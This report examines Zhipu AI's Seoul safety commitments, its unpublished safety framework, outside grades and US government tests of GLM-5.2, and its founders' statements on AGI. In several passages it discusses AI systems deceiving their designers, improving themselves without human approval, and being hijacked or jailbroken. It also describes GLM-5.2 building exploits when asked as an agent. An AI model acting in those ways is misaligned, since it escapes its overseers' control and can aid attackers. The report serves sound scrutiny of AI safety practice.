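# Zhipu AI's public AI safety commitments and its leaders' statements on AI risk

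## What did Zhipu promise at the Seoul summit in May 2024?

Zhipu AI is a Beijing company that develops large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. On 21 May 2024, it and 15 other companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises that the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16. Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it measures severe risks from its most capable models, what level of risk it will not accept, and how it stays below that level.

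### The company and its leaders

Tang Jie, Zhang Peng and Liu Debing founded Zhipu in June 2019. According to Caixin Global's *This Trio Is Charting the Course for China's Leading AI Developer* (2026), the three had met at the Knowledge Engineering Group, a laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The laboratory's head, Li Juanzi, sits on Zhipu's board. In a draft listing document of December 2025, Zhipu said it was founded to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. In August 2022, the company unveiled GLM-130B, one of its GLM models, with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). By late June 2026, its GLM-5.2 was second in the world on a ranking for web-development coding, behind Claude Fable 5 from the American developer Anthropic.

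In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, which stops suppliers from sending American technology to listed organisations without a licence. A February 2026 Reuters story, carried by Stockopedia, still described the company as facing US sanctions. Its shares had begun trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, as TechNode's *Zhipu AI becomes the world's first public company centered on AGI* (2026) reported. The English name on its filings was Knowledge Atlas Technology until July 2026, when it became Z.AI Co., Ltd. and kept its stock code, 2513, according to the HKEX notice *Change of Company English Name* (2026).

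Zhang Peng is a co-founder, an executive director and the chief executive. Tang Jie's title is less certain. TechNode and China Daily (2026) both called Tang the chief scientist on the day of the listing, as did Caixin Global in July 2026. But in the prospectus of 30 December 2025, which the website saranormous reposts partly in Chinese, the company names Zhang Bo, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, as its chief scientist. It lists Tang as a co-founder and one of the controlling shareholders, with 6.10 per cent of the shares after the offering, against 0.09 per cent in Zhang Peng's own name. Tang is also not among the nine directors listed in Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Clarification Announcement* (2026), dated 7 July. Tang may have become chief scientist after the prospectus came out, or journalists may be using the title loosely. The filings support calling Tang a co-founder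 and controlling shareholder, the latter as part of a group that acts together by agreement and held about 33 per cent of the company before the offering.

### The eight commitments

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an unofficial copy of the short text that the signatories agreed to. The text applies only to "frontier AI", which it defines as general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models. In a list that precedes the numbered commitments, the companies promised to follow existing good practices. They would attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), guard unreleased model weights against thieves and disloyal insiders, reward outsiders who report flaws, help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, and report publicly what their models can and cannot do. They also promised to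 work towards sharing information, prioritise research on the risks that frontier AI poses to society, and apply the technology to the world's greatest challenges.

The eight numbered commitments fall under three outcomes, with five under Outcome 1, which concerns managing risk. Under commitment I, a company assesses a model's risks across its life cycle, always before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It considers what the model can do, the setting in which people will use it and how well the safeguards work. It should also consider, as appropriate, the results of evaluations by independent testers or its home government.

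Under Commitment II, a signatory sets thresholds at which a severe risk counts as intolerable unless the company adequately mitigates it. The signatory explains how it chose the thresholds, gives specific examples of intolerable situations and monitors how close its models come to crossing them. It should seek input from trusted actors, including its home government where appropriate, which for Zhipu means the Chinese government. A threshold can be based on a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or how the company deploys the model, but it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed it.

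In commitment III, Zhipu promises to explain how it will find and apply measures that keep risk within the thresholds, such as changing the model's behaviour or securing its unreleased weights. Under commitment IV, it must set out in advance what it will do if a model's risk reaches a threshold. It may continue to develop and deploy the model only if it judges that the risk left after mitigation would stay below that threshold. In commitment V, it promises to keep investing in this work and to take account of new science and international standards.

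Outcome 2, on accountability, contains only commitment VI, under which the company builds an internal governance structure and assigns people, responsibilities and sufficient resources to the work. Outcome 3 covers transparency. Under commitment VII, signatories publish how they are implementing the other commitments, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit for society. They should still share the withheld detail with trusted actors such as their home governments. Under commitment VIII, they are asked to explain "how, if at all," governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing their risks, their framework and their adherence to it.

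The strongest promise is at the end of commitment IV, where the signatories agree to give up a model entirely, neither building nor releasing it, when no safeguards would bring its risks under the thresholds. This goes further than a promise to delay a product, because a company that honoured it might have to abandon a training run. In the UK government's press release on the signing, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed it as a commitment to halt models that pose extreme risks until their makers can make them safe. But the clause depends entirely on the thresholds set under commitment II, and if a company has not published any, outsiders cannot tell when it ought to stop.

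The signatories were to publish their frameworks by the next summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris, which opened on 10 February 2025. This gave them a little under nine months. In December 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with published policies. Zhipu was still not among them.

### An example: help with cyberattacks

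Suppose a signatory is about to release a model that writes software well and might therefore help someone break into computer networks. The commitments do not name cyberattacks or any other particular danger, but cyberattacks could plausibly count as a severe risk.

The company's framework would have to set a threshold for intolerable risk. The threshold might be that the model must not enable a person without specialist training to take over a network with the defences of an ordinary mid-sized firm. The company would explain why it chose that threshold and not, say, the discovery of a single unknown software flaw. It would also say whom it had consulted and describe at least one intolerable case concretely, perhaps an attack that shuts down a hospital's systems.

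It would then need a way to measure this, such as running the model against simulated company networks, once without safeguards to see what it can do and once with them to see how much they prevent. Repeating the test during training would show how fast the model was approaching the threshold. The framework would also describe the safeguards (training the model to refuse, watching accounts for signs of abuse, protecting the weights from theft) and specify who could stop the release if they fell short and what would have to change before work resumed. It would name the people responsible and disclose whether outside testers were involved.

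All this belongs in the framework, which is due before the Paris summit. The timing is looser for test results on a particular model. The company must assess the model before deployment and promises to report its capabilities and limitations publicly, but it does not promise to publish the results before release. A signatory could put the model on sale and issue the report some weeks later without breaking the commitment.

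Zhipu cannot monitor accounts or cut off an abuser when its model runs on someone else's computer, and it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. In 2024 it earned 84.5 per cent of its revenue from models installed on customers' own infrastructure. By June 2025 it had released more than 50 open-source models, which developers had downloaded over 45 million times, according to the prospectus reposted by saranormous. The commitments contain no special provision for models running outside the developer's control, and their references to securing weights cover only unreleased ones. A developer that releases its weights therefore has to address nearly all risks beforehand, while the promise not to deploy can still have an effect.

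### What each company decides for itself

The commitments leave signatories a great deal of discretion. They choose which severe risks to cover, where to set the thresholds and how to test for them. They also decide how far to involve outsiders, and the words "if at all" in commitment VIII allow them to involve none. The qualification "as appropriate" occurs four times in the eight commitments. Companies may change their approach as the science develops, if they publicly explain the change and their reasons.

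The commitments cover frontier AI, so a company whose models trail the leaders could argue that they don't apply to it. Zhipu would find that difficult to argue, because in its draft listing document it cited to investors an evaluation by its industry consultant, Frost & Sullivan, that ranked GLM-4.5 third in the world across twelve benchmarks in July 2025.

The promises are "voluntary commitments", with no inspector, no penalty and no procedure for removing a signatory that breaks them. Bengio said in the same statement that regulation would have to accompany them. Computer Weekly's *16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) reports that the British technology ministry, asked when it would push for mandatory commitments, said the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". There was already some reason to doubt voluntary commitments. Four major developers had agreed at the previous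 summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, to open their systems to testing before release, and Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the promised access.

Supporters expected publicity to partly substitute for legal enforcement. Ben Garfinkel, the director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, said that the commitments would help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough for safety. This hope is reasonable for companies that publish a framework, because readers can compare it with what the companies do. When a company publishes nothing, the public can see that it missed the deadline but learns very little about how it handles risk.

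### The only Chinese signatory

Nine of the first 16 signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, gave a supportive statement for the press release.

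The British government emphasized that the list now included companies from the world's two biggest AI powers, China and the United States. Ya-Qin Zhang, who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua, also welcomed the mix of Chinese, American and international firms. The mix matters because limits accepted by developers in only one of the two leading countries do not bind those in the other, and each side can cite the other as a reason not to slow down.

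Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Scott Singer (2025), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, regarded the absence of other Chinese companies as a substantial limitation. He reported that the people behind the commitments had approached Chinese companies before the summit, and thought that those that stayed away did not necessarily lack interest. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic counterpart, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, through an industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry. Singer counted 16 of the 17 as new to promises of this kind, which implies that the other was Zhipu.

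Both sets of promises cover red-teaming, transparency and internal organisation, but only the Chinese set specifically mentions safety measures for open-source models. They differ mainly on thresholds. Singer found that the Seoul commitments centre on red lines and on what a company does when it reaches one, and suggested that Beijing might see such lines as too restrictive while it was trying to encourage the industry. In Seoul, Zhipu had therefore accepted an obligation on thresholds that most of its domestic competitors had not.

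On 7 February 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, the British government added four companies to the list of signatories. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) identified them as the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI and the American companies Nvidia and Magic. Ten months later, Zhipu's prospectus still described it as the only Chinese AI company to have signed the commitments alongside international peers. That was true on the day of the Seoul summit, but by the time of the prospectus the list included three Chinese companies.

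## What has Zhipu published since then?

By spring 2026, more than a year after the Paris deadline, Zhipu had still not published a safety framework. The best evidence is the company's own answer to a questionnaire in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, has experts grade AI developers. The institute sent out the questionnaire on 20 April. When asked about the framework that signatories had promised in Seoul, Zhipu chose the answer "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". The "yet" is the questionnaire's wording, so the answer is not a promise to publish one.

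METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists what the signatories have published, also shows no policy from Zhipu. Eight signatories still had no published policy in December 2025. Of these, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other six had published nothing of the kind. They were all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) and three from elsewhere (Inflection AI, Mistral AI and the Technology Innovation Institute).

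An English-language tracker could miss a document on one of Zhipu's Chinese sites, but Zhipu would have had good reason to mention it when the institute asked. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so its index would not include a framework published later that year.

### What Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute

Zhipu returned the questionnaire for the July 2026 index. The other two Chinese companies in the index, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, did not, and neither did xAI or Mistral. Zhipu's answers describe more safety work than one might expect from a company without a framework.

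Zhipu reported that its Safety Center has more than ten technical staff. The team works on the safety of current products, for example by building classifiers that catch harmful content and blocking jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). Zhipu also ticked all five elements of emergency response on the form. These include a tested ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours, a live drill in the past year and round-the-clock contacts with government agencies. The company keeps logs of its own staff's use of its models for at least 30 days and checks them for abnormal activity.

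The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they had a formal written policy of notifying the authorities when tests show that a model exceeds their "unacceptable-risk" threshold, defined on the form as a level that bars deployment under the company's own framework. Zhipu answered that its policy requires it to notify a regulator promptly. Either it has a threshold that it has not published, or it chose the closest available answer. If a threshold exists, Zhipu has already done some of the work that commitment II requires and could publish the threshold with little effort.

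Zhipu also said that it had an internal plan for keeping AGI controllable, safe and beneficial, but that it had not published the plan because the field was developing rapidly and the solutions were still uncertain. That is a poor reason for withholding a safety framework, since the Seoul commitments expressly allow companies to revise their approach as the science develops.

Zhipu said it had not commissioned any independent organisation to test its most capable model for dangerous capabilities before release. The other four companies that answered (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI) all reported outside testing, although some paid their testers.

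The questionnaire also covered tests in which a developer deliberately trains its model to excel at a dangerous task and measures how good it becomes. Zhipu reported doing this for deceptive behaviour and autonomy, but not for biological, chemical or cyber risks. The gap matters because Zhipu releases its models' weights, and anyone who downloads them can do the same training. OpenAI ran such tests for biology and cybersecurity on its open-weight model, gpt-oss, and published the results.

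All these answers are the company's own account, and the institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify what companies tell it.

### The grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave Zhipu an overall grade of D, with a score of 1.12 out of 4.3. In July 2026 its grade fell to D-, with a score of 0.88. Zhipu ranked fifth both times, among eight developers in the first ranking and nine in the second.

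| Area | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D+ | F |
| Current harms | D | C- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- |
| Existential safety | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D | F |
| Information sharing | C- | D |

Zhipu received a D- on the July scale for safety frameworks, although an F means that a company has no credible framework. According to the Future of Life Institute, companies without a framework gained marks only for signing commitments, and Zhipu and Alibaba gained a little more for having dedicated safety teams. Mistral, which also signed in Seoul and published nothing, received an F, so the safety team seems to explain Zhipu's higher grade.

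Zhipu received a failing grade for risk assessment because it had published little for reviewers to assess. The index notes that the company has no clear governance structure or channel for whistleblowers. It calls Zhipu more transparent than its Chinese peers, but describes the company's deference to government guidance as "complete passivity" towards the dangers of highly advanced AI. It repeats this criticism word for word for Alibaba and DeepSeek.

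The fall of 0.24 points is weak evidence that Zhipu's conduct got worse, because reviewers decide for themselves how to weigh the indicators, the panel gained a member between editions, and the institute added two indicators on current harms. The institute's count of research papers that could help avert extreme risks is more concrete. It found none by Zhipu between 2023 and May 2026, compared with four by Alibaba and 46 by Anthropic.

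### The Chinese commitments of December 2024

A table in the July 2026 index seems to list Zhipu, along with DeepSeek and Alibaba, as a signatory of the Chinese industry's commitments. Singer's count for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) also implied that Zhipu had signed.

The Chinese text calls for companies to "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines" rather than thresholds. A baseline could serve much the same purpose, but the Seoul text also requires that a breach be detectable. The Future of Life Institute looked for a counterpart in the July 2025 version of the Chinese text and entered "Not Applicable".

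The Chinese text is fairly specific about incidents. Signatories promise emergency procedures for their infrastructure, clear lines of responsibility, and improvements after an incident. Zhipu's answers about drills and duty rosters fit these commitments well.

Under the Chinese text, signatories should also disclose how they govern safety and describe their models' capabilities and limitations. They should warn the public of potential risks, for instance in model documentation or service agreements. Under these domestic commitments, Zhipu therefore has little excuse for releasing a powerful model without discussing its dangers.

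### What came with GLM-5 and GLM-5.2

Zhipu's technical report on GLM-5, from early 2026, gives a score of 43.2 per cent on CyberGym, a public benchmark that measures whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. The score is relevant to cyberattacks, but the Future of Life Institute concluded that the report presents it as a measure of ability rather than as part of a risk assessment. The institute also found no details of any evaluation for biological or chemical risks. Zhipu had told the institute that the model it released was the same version that went through its final round of safety evaluations. If that is accurate, Zhipu did carry out some evaluations, but outsiders do not know what they covered.

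Zhipu released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) compares CAISI's measurements with Zhipu's reported results. Zhipu had called GLM-5.2 the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks and placed it between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Zhipu had reported no benchmark results for cyberattack capabilities, safeguards against misuse or resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

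CAISI ran tests in all these areas. For cyber capabilities, it used ExploitBench, in which a model receives a version of the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser and a patch for a known flaw. The model then tries to build the most powerful attack it can. The test covers 41 flaws, and the score is the share of possible steps towards a full attack that the model achieves. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent, against 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On a set of 285 hacking puzzles, GLM-5.2 solved 39.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 solved 70.5. Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities to be level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier.

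GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious cyber questions CAISI asked it, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI had it carry out ten ExploitBench tasks as an agent, working through many steps with software tools. Those tasks involved building attacks but didn't state a malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct.

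GLM-5.2 did better on hijacking. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded, and it withstood automated attempts to devise new attacks longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American models.

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own servers, so it did not test any filters that Zhipu applies to its online service. The American models had their developers' filters switched on in the safeguard tests. The comparison fairly shows what someone gets by downloading GLM-5.2, but it may understate the protection on Zhipu's own platform. CAISI is also part of the US Commerce Department, which put Zhipu on its Entity List. This raises the possibility of bias, although the good marks CAISI gave the model for hijacking are evidence against simple bias.

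Under the Seoul commitments, Zhipu should have assessed GLM-5.2 before releasing it and compared the result with a published threshold. The model would quite possibly have passed. GPT-5.5 scored nearly twice as high as GLM-5.2 on both cyber tests, and OpenAI rated it "High", below "Critical", the top level in OpenAI's framework. So the release did not necessarily break commitment IV, but outsiders cannot check this without a published threshold.

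Users can remove the refusals from an open-weight model once they have downloaded it, so CAISI treats its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. A framework for such a model would have to assess it as if it refused nothing. Zhipu's 12-hour withdrawal also cannot affect copies that people have already downloaded.

### The commitments and the evidence

The table compares the eight Seoul commitments with the public evidence up to July 2026. Most entries are based on Zhipu's answers to the questionnaire, which it gave before releasing GLM-5.2.

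| Seoul commitment | Public evidence on Zhipu |
|---|---|
| I. Assess risks, always before deployment | Zhipu reports safety evaluations but has given no details of tests for biological or chemical risks. For GLM-5.2 it reported no cyber or safeguard results. |
| II. Set thresholds for intolerable risk | No published threshold. One answer implies that an internal one may exist. |
| III. Explain how mitigations will keep risk within the thresholds | Zhipu mentions classifiers, jailbreak prevention and monitoring, but ties none of them to a level of risk. |
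| IV. Set out what happens if a model reaches a threshold | Zhipu reports an emergency plan and a policy of notifying a regulator. It has not published conditions for halting development or release. |
| V. Keep investing in safety | A team of more than ten technical staff. The institute found no papers on extreme risks. |
| VI. Assign responsibilities and resources | Zhipu reports a named incident commander and a duty roster, but has published no overall governance structure. |
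| VII. Publish how it is implementing the commitments | No framework. The questionnaire answers are the nearest substitute. |
| VIII. Explain what part outsiders play | Zhipu says it commissioned no independent testing before release. |

The evidence is weakest on commitments II and VII. Zhipu may well be doing much of what it promised on emergency response and internal monitoring, but it has published too little for anyone to confirm this.

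### How much allowance should Zhipu get?

The promises are voluntary, and other companies also fell short. In February 2025, nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the 16 original signatories had not fully met the commitment, including Mistral, Meta and xAI. xAI had only a draft then and finished its framework in August. Outsiders can still read a late framework, however, and Zhipu has used its signature to promote itself to investors.

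A more serious defence is that published frameworks have not constrained companies much. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Google DeepMind wrote in its first framework that it "would put on hold" further work in certain cases. In the second version it said only that its response might include a pause, and in the third it made no such commitment. On this view, Zhipu has only skipped a document it could have rewritten later. But readers can see how Google DeepMind's commitment weakened because the company published each version, while outsiders would not know if Zhipu had relaxed an internal threshold since 2024.

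Zhipu can also point out that Chinese law already requires it to give regulators information that the public does not see. The Seoul commitments make an exception for sensitive details, which could justify some of this secrecy but would be hard to apply to the whole framework. If Zhipu's answer about notifying a regulator is accurate, Chinese officials may one day learn that a model has crossed a risk threshold that the company has never published.

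## What have Zhang Peng and Tang Jie said about AGI and its risks?

Zhang Peng and Tang Jie have each signed a joint statement in which scientists treat advanced AI as a grave danger to the world. Their own statements have been milder. Zhang mostly discusses AGI as a goal that Zhipu can reach. Tang spent little of his 2023 and 2024 lectures on safety, but in a July 2026 letter he made it one of four research priorities and also announced plans for AI systems that train themselves.

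### The statements they signed in 2024

Both statements came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The IDAIS website lists Zhang as a signatory of the Beijing statement of March 2024 and Tang as a signatory of the Venice statement of September 2024.

IDAIS's Beijing text, the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" and proposed five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, unduly increase its own power, or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. Nor should it be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers about whether it could cross the other lines. The signatories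 put the burden of proof on developers and asked both developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, found Zhang's signature notable, writing in its newsletter *AI Safety in China* that he had not previously expressed major concerns about the risks of frontier AI. It added that the statement had no binding requirements, so it did not commit Zhipu to any concrete measure.

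Zhipu made its more concrete promises two months later in Seoul. In the UK government's press release, Zhang said that AGI could transform many aspects of life and brought "the crucial responsibility of ensuring AI safety". He wanted developers to prioritize measures that align AI with human values and ethical standards. He did not mention any particular danger or any thresholds. Most of the other executives in the press release were equally general.

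In Venice, Tang and the other signatories called AI safety a "global public good". They proposed international agreements on preparing for emergencies and more research into how to verify developers' and states' safety claims. They also called for "safety assurance frameworks", a more comprehensive set of safety guarantees for advanced systems.

### Zhang Peng on superintelligence and AGI

Zhang spoke about superintelligence, AI that surpasses human ability, on 30 September 2025, the day Zhipu released its GLM-4.6 model. The week before, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had predicted that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade. According to Reuters, Zhang found the concept too vague to say when it would arrive. He thought that reaching or exceeding human intelligence by 2030 might mean "surpassing humans in one or several aspects" while AI still fell far short in many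 others.

That forecast was cautious, but it is little reassurance about safety, because a system could be worse than people at most things and still hack well enough to shut down a hospital. Under the Seoul commitments, one dangerous ability could be enough to cross a threshold. Reuters reported no comment from Zhang on this, though its article was a short piece about a product launch.

Zhang discussed AGI at greater length in an interview with Fang Sanwen, founder of the Chinese investment platform Xueqiu. The English transcript, Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, is undated but appears to be from 2026. Zhang said that AGI has no authoritative definition, but that developers can very probably achieve it if they define it sensibly. He said one common view is that AI counts as AGI once it reaches the average human level across a range of abilities. Zhipu once divided the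 path into five levels: learning and compressing knowledge, reasoning, self-learning, rudimentary consciousness and full consciousness. Zhang placed today's models around the middle of the self-learning level.

Zhang came closest to discussing danger when Fang asked about people's fear of losing their jobs. He granted that AI may know more than the average person and that people do not yet know how to live with it harmoniously. But he said humanity had come through earlier upheavals, so AI "may not be an absolute crisis" and might even speed up human evolution. This is a reasonable reply to worries about employment, but it does not apply to the risks in the Beijing statement, because earlier technologies could not copy themselves or deceive their makers.

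Zhang also described today's AI as a black box. He said developers judge it by its inputs and outputs and cannot fully take it apart and explain why it works. This is one of the main reasons safety researchers worry about advanced models, but Zhang raised it only when discussing whether engineers can reproduce human intelligence. He did not mention misuse, loss of control or the Seoul commitments, and Fang, whose audience is investors, did not ask about them.

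### Tang Jie's earlier lectures

Tang's interest in explaining how models work goes back at least to 2023. In slides from about August of that year, *大模型时代的认知智能* ("Cognitive intelligence in the era of large models"), he set out a ten-year plan. The first goal was to match OpenAI within a year. Models should produce trustworthy, safe and explainable content after three years and be able to reflect on their own decisions after five. AGI would come after ten years, with machines that discover scientific laws and have rudimentary consciousness.

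In 2024 Tang presented *The ChatGLM's Road to AGI* at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Only one of its 66 slides touches on the dangers of advanced AI. That slide lists "SuperIntelligence and SuperAlignment" under plans for GLM-4.5 and later models. Superalignment is research on keeping AI systems more capable than people in line with human intentions. Tang may have said more aloud than the slides show.

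Tang seems to have been more concerned with catching up at the time. In another lecture that year, *GLM*, he said ChatGPT and GPT-4 had shown that Chinese research on large models was a generation behind. By June 2026 he was much more confident. When Elon Musk guessed that Chinese models might reach the level of Anthropic's Claude Fable early in 2027, Tang replied that it would not take that long, according to a headline on the financial site Wallstreetcn.

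### The letter of 11 July 2026

Tang's fullest statement on AGI is an internal letter titled "The giant wave has arrived", which he addressed to everyone at Zhipu and also to "partners who care about the future of artificial intelligence". 36Kr published the full Chinese text the same day in *智谱创始人唐杰发布内部信* (2026).

Tang probably wrote the letter partly for investors. Yang Liang reported in *股价暴跌后，智谱老板唐杰发内部信* (2026) that early shareholders had been free to sell a first batch of shares since 8 July, and that the share price fell by more than 19 per cent the day before the letter. A TMTPost commentary, *巨浪已来，还是压力已至* (2026), described the letter as a typical message to the capital markets, which would value Zhipu differently if they believed it could become the next OpenAI.

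Tang defines AGI as the sum of all humanity's intelligence. He writes that the only test of reaching it is the ability to create original knowledge on the level of the theory of relativity. This is much stricter than the average-human standard that Zhang described to Fang. Tang's test makes sense as a scientific ambition but would be a poor guide to danger, since a model could help someone attack a power grid long before it could pass. Tang does not claim that the dangers begin only with AGI, but he offers no earlier warning sign.

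He describes three "peaks" on the way to AGI. The first is long-horizon tasks, in which a model plans and works for weeks, months or even years. His example is a model that continuously searches software for vulnerabilities, an ability an attacker would also want. He compares this to learning how a top security expert thinks and then amplifying that thinking with a machine's endurance.

The second peak is a system of autonomous agents that work together around the clock, which Tang expects to lead to fully automated companies. He argues that three problems that seemed to require a fundamental breakthrough are gradually going away. In his view, models are approaching a form of memory because they can take in very long texts and look up documents, frequent new versions approximate continual learning, and the best models are beginning to evaluate their own work.

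The third peak is "self-evolving" AI. Tang writes that models already write code, prepare data and train other models, which saves people's time but uses some computing power. He suspects that foreign companies are planning clusters of one or two million chips largely for this purpose. He thinks speed matters most, because a developer that improves its models faster will pull a generation ahead.

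Beyond the peaks, Tang expects AI to learn what "I" means, then develop human emotion and finally consciousness. He calls the path to superintelligence irreversible and cites a Google DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI*, in support. In its scenario, no single model exceeds human level, but the number of human-level AI systems worldwide grows tenfold each year and reaches 100 million after five years. Because these systems could think much faster than people and copy experience to one another freely, together they would amount to a superintelligence. The argument depends on computing power continuing to grow, which governments and companies can influence, so it does not show that the path is irreversible.

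### The "Touch High" plan

Tang's response is a plan called "Touch High", under which Zhipu will invest for two years in reaching AGI and not pursue short-term income from applications. He presents this as continuing the course Zhipu took on the day it listed in January, when it returned fully to foundation model research. Zhang, by contrast, had told Fang that China generally takes an approach of steady progress, in which companies turn each stage into something useful and do not focus only on the end goal.

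The plan has four priorities, the first three of which correspond to the peaks. For long tasks, Zhipu wants a new kind of memory and models that can break a goal such as designing a cancer drug into thousands of steps. For autonomous agents, it wants a society of thousands of AI systems with different skills and "personalities" that debate, check one another's code and allocate resources. For "fully self training", it plans to generate training data artificially and have AI systems compete against each other to produce new knowledge. It would also let a system restructure its own code inside a secure sandbox closed off from other computers. Tang writes that the aim is to free the speed of evolution from the physical limits of human engineers.

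The last priority is "extreme safety governance", which Tang says he most wants to emphasise and discusses at the greatest length. He writes that Zhipu rejects safety patches added from outside and will build human ethics, social norms and national law into the model's value function as basic axioms. It will also invest heavily in mechanistic interpretability, research that explains a model's decisions from its internal workings, and take part in international governance to prevent misuse. Tang points out that a leading foreign developer has held back its best model from full public release because of the risks. He concludes that work on superintelligence and superalignment must advance together.

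### Would the safety plan work?

When a model is trained with rewards, a value function estimates how much future reward an action or situation will bring. Tang does not explain how a law could become an axiom in this function. Laws are general and sometimes contradict each other, and a model that learns them from examples may learn an approximation that fails in unfamiliar cases. It is also unclear what should happen when ethics and national law conflict. Tang writes that AI must serve both human wellbeing and national strategy, but does not say which comes first.

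Values built into the model would stay with it when people download the weights, unlike filters on Zhipu's own service. But users who can remove a model's refusals can probably remove its axioms too.

The money for interpretability is potentially the most important part of the plan. If researchers could read a model's reasons from its internal workings, they could check whether it had learned the values its developer intended or only behaved well during tests. This would address the black-box problem Zhang described.

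The Chinese text puts the spending at 百亿级资源, or resources on the order of ten billion. National Business Daily's *智谱创始人唐杰发布内部信* (2026) uses the same wording. English-language reports by The Standard and TechNode covered the safety priority but omitted the figure. Tang does not name a currency. If he meant yuan, the sum would be almost six times the annualised revenue of Zhipu's online model platform, which 36Kr put at 1.7 billion yuan in March 2026. "Resources" could also include computing power and staff time.

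Such an investment would be a large change for a company with a small safety team and no known papers on extreme risks. TMTPost saw the letter's emphasis on safety as very close to Anthropic's approach. The language is close, but Anthropic has also published a great deal of interpretability research. Papers, a named research team or a line for this spending in Zhipu's accounts would be better evidence than the letter that Zhipu is following the same path.

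### Self-training without a stopping point

The self-training plan is hard to reconcile with the Beijing red lines. Zhang signed them, agreeing that no AI system should improve itself or create new systems of similar or greater ability without explicit human approval and assistance. Zhipu could comply if people reviewed and approved each round of changes. But Tang wants self-training because human engineers are slow, and he does not mention approval. He is not listed among the signatories.

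A sandbox reduces the risk that a system will affect other computers while it is rewriting itself, but it offers no protection once Zhipu releases the rewritten system. If the system has changed its own code in ways its developers do not understand, they need a way to decide whether it is safe to release, and interpretability research may not be advanced enough to help them.

Tang also does not say what finding would make Zhipu stop. His demand that superintelligence and superalignment advance in step could mean that Zhipu will slow down if alignment falls behind, or only that both will receive funding. The rest of the letter supports the weaker reading, since Tang calls the trend irreversible and writes that anything short of the summit is failure.

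Tang's letter was meant to rally staff, so it is not surprising that it lacks detailed stopping rules. Companies usually put these in a safety framework, but Zhipu has not published one to supplement the letter's general assurances.

### Is openness safer?

Tang argues that real safety comes from building, sharing and supervising AI widely and in the open, and that closed technology cannot provide it. He cites GLM-5.2, which anyone may download, run and use commercially, as proof of Zhipu's position. He writes that frontier intelligence should not belong to a few people or be revocable at any time under a few rules.

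The main objection rests on the same fact, that a developer cannot withdraw a model people have already downloaded, even if it turns out to be dangerous. Scientists at the 2026 IDAIS meeting in London warned that people with minimal technical skills would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), they called for stronger safeguards on frontier models. Such safeguards are hard to maintain on a model that anyone can modify. The Beijing signatories, including Zhang, had already wanted governments to be able to stem the distribution of dangerous models.

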